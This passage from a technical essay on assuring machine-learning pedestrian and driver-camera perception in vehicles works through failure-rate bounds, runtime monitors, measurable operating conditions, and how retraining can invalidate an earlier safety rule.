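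The claims combine into one limit. Let q be the share of pedestrian encounters in which the condition holds. In a share m of those encounters, the monitor fails to notice it, and in a share s it notices but the response fails. Let u be the upper limit on the real miss rate in all other encounters. If every unnoticed condition counts as a failure, the overall failure rate F satisfies

F ≤ (1 − q) × u + q × (m + s).

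Suppose that q is 3%, m is 1% and s is 0.1%. The staged encounters in daylight gave an upper limit of 3.6% for u. The overall limit is then

0.97 × 3.6% + 0.03 × 1.1% ≈ 3.5%.

Nearly all of this comes from encounters outside the rule. A perfect monitor and a perfect response would lower the limit by only 0.03 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the rule's precision, because the argument doesn't rely on the network working inside the rule. The manufacturer could therefore exclude the region without proving how often the real network fails there.

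The two claims about the simulator matter only for u. If the manufacturer had enough real tests outside the rule, it could drop both. But showing that u is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and simulated runs can replace some of these only if a component that passes in simulation would also pass with real sensors. Dong and colleagues similarly accept simulation in an assurance case only if its fidelity is justifiable, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world testing validates it.

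### Conditions that a vehicle can measure

The shuttle can calculate the sun's direction from the time and its position, but the rule may still be hard to apply. Suppose the simulated roads were flat and the rule covers sun heights below 10 degrees. On a real road with a 6% slope, a shuttle driving uphill tilts back by 3.4 degrees. If the sun ahead is 12 degrees above the horizon, it is only 8.6 degrees above the camera's line of sight. A monitor that uses the height above the horizon would let the shuttle continue, even though the sun is within the range where the rule predicts failure. The shuttle therefore needs a tilt sensor, and the rule must include a margin for the sensor's error.

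Clouds and buildings are less of a safety problem. If they hide the sun, its calculated position triggers an unnecessary stop, which reduces availability.

The shuttle can't measure some simulated conditions at all. A simulator can compute the exact angle at which sunlight strikes a pedestrian's coat from the direction of the light and the orientation of the coat's surface. A rule could be that the network fails when this angle is below 15 degrees. As with the car detector's distance rule, the shuttle must first detect the pedestrian to find the coat's orientation, so it can't enforce the rule when the network misses the pedestrian.

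Engineers could replace the coat rule with a broader condition that the shuttle can measure, such as any low sun, but this would exclude many scenes that the network handles well. Otherwise they have to include the coat failures in u and show that they are rare enough. A car can't reliably check SMIRK's limit of one pedestrian either, because counting pedestrians requires already having solved the detection task.

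Rules based on image properties are easier to check on the road, since a car can always calculate the brightness of its own camera image. Salvi and colleagues' rules also use weather, type of road and time of day, which came from human labels. Salvi and colleagues assume that a separate monitor detects when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. That monitor would probably need another perception system to recognise the weather, with its own error rate.

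*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes the same problem for runway detection. The operational design domain requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply, but the dataset has no information on weather or lighting. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the position data stayed the same, so this monitor could not detect the fog. They added another monitor that rejects images whose brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges is unusual compared with the training images. It can reject foggy images, but only if the fog changes one of those properties enough.

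### How often the condition occurs

Dong and colleagues weight the error rate in each small cell of the input space by the operational distribution. On artificial data with two input values, the unweighted average error rate across all cells was 0.30%, but the weighted rate was 0.49% because the errors clustered where inputs were most common.

Their model also carries the uncertainty in both numbers through to the total. For a cell with frequency p and error rate e, the variance of its contribution is

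e² × Var(p) + p² × Var(e) + Var(p) × Var(e).

In the bad corner of the invented driver-camera table, the network fails 80% of the time, and drivers spend 0.5% of their time there. If the standard error is 2 percentage points for the failure rate and 0.2 percentage points for the frequency, uncertainty about the frequency adds 256 times as much variance to the estimate of this corner's contribution to the overall failure rate as uncertainty about the failure rate does. Better driving records would therefore improve the estimate, while rendering more images of this corner would hardly help.

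The basic version of the model assumes that the collected data have the same mix of conditions as the system meets in service. Dong and colleagues point out that this is often false, because developers balance their training data so that the network does well on every category. For SMIRK's data, Borg and colleagues chose a mix of men, women and children that resembles fatal accidents in Sweden, with a larger share of women to limit bias. This mix is sensible for training but doesn't show how often a car meets each group. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the estimated frequencies during operation and watching for sudden changes.

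### What the vehicle does when the rule applies

The safe response to a rejected object depends on whether a human is driving. When SMIRK's safety cage rejects an object, the car doesn't brake, and control stays with the human driver, who is supposed to be watching the road. A driverless shuttle can't do this, so it has to slow down, stop or rely on another sensor, and each option needs its own evidence.

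A monitor that checks single images also needs a rule for when to act. If the fuzzy monitor's rejections were scattered evenly, it would reject about one image every three seconds. A shuttle that stopped each time would be useless, and probably dangerous in traffic. Waiting for five rejections in a row would filter out most of the isolated ones, but at 40 km/h and ten images per second, the vehicle would travel more than five metres before responding.

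*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends judging a monitor within the whole system. Engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the unnecessary interventions it made. This test includes delays and bad stops, which a table of accepted and rejected images leaves out.

### After retraining

Retraining can make a network look better while invalidating its rule. Suppose engineers retrain the invented driver-camera network on images from the bad corner. The failure rate there falls from 80% to 10%, but the rate for a turned head under a low lamp rises from 6% to 30%. The overall failure rate on evenly spread test images still roughly halves, from 22.5% to 11%.

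The old rule still excludes the corner, which is now the safer of the two conditions with a turned head. Outside the rule, the failure rate in service rises from 1.3% to

(0.90 × 1% + 0.06 × 3% + 0.035 × 30%) / 0.995 ≈ 2.1%.

The original assurance case claimed that this rate was below 2%, so the claim is now false even though nobody changed the rule or the car's response to it.

After each retraining, engineers must recheck for the new network that the rule fits the simulator and that the simulator fits the world. If the rule still uses the same condition, the records of how often that condition occurs and the evidence that the vehicle can measure it remain valid. Salay and colleagues designed their template for such changes. The list of dangerous driving situations depends on the vehicle and the traffic, so a new detector mostly changes the error rates at the bottom of the argument.

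Salvi and colleagues' method can continue learning from an existing set of rules when a retrained network arrives. This saves time, but the updated rules may mix the behaviour of two networks. If engineers add 500 results from the new network to the 6,127 from the old one and weight each result equally, 92% of the evidence still comes from a network the car no longer uses. They can avoid this by running the new network on all the old labelled images and learning the rules again from scratch. That takes computing time but no new photographs, and a safety expert would still have to review the new rules and the monitor built from them.
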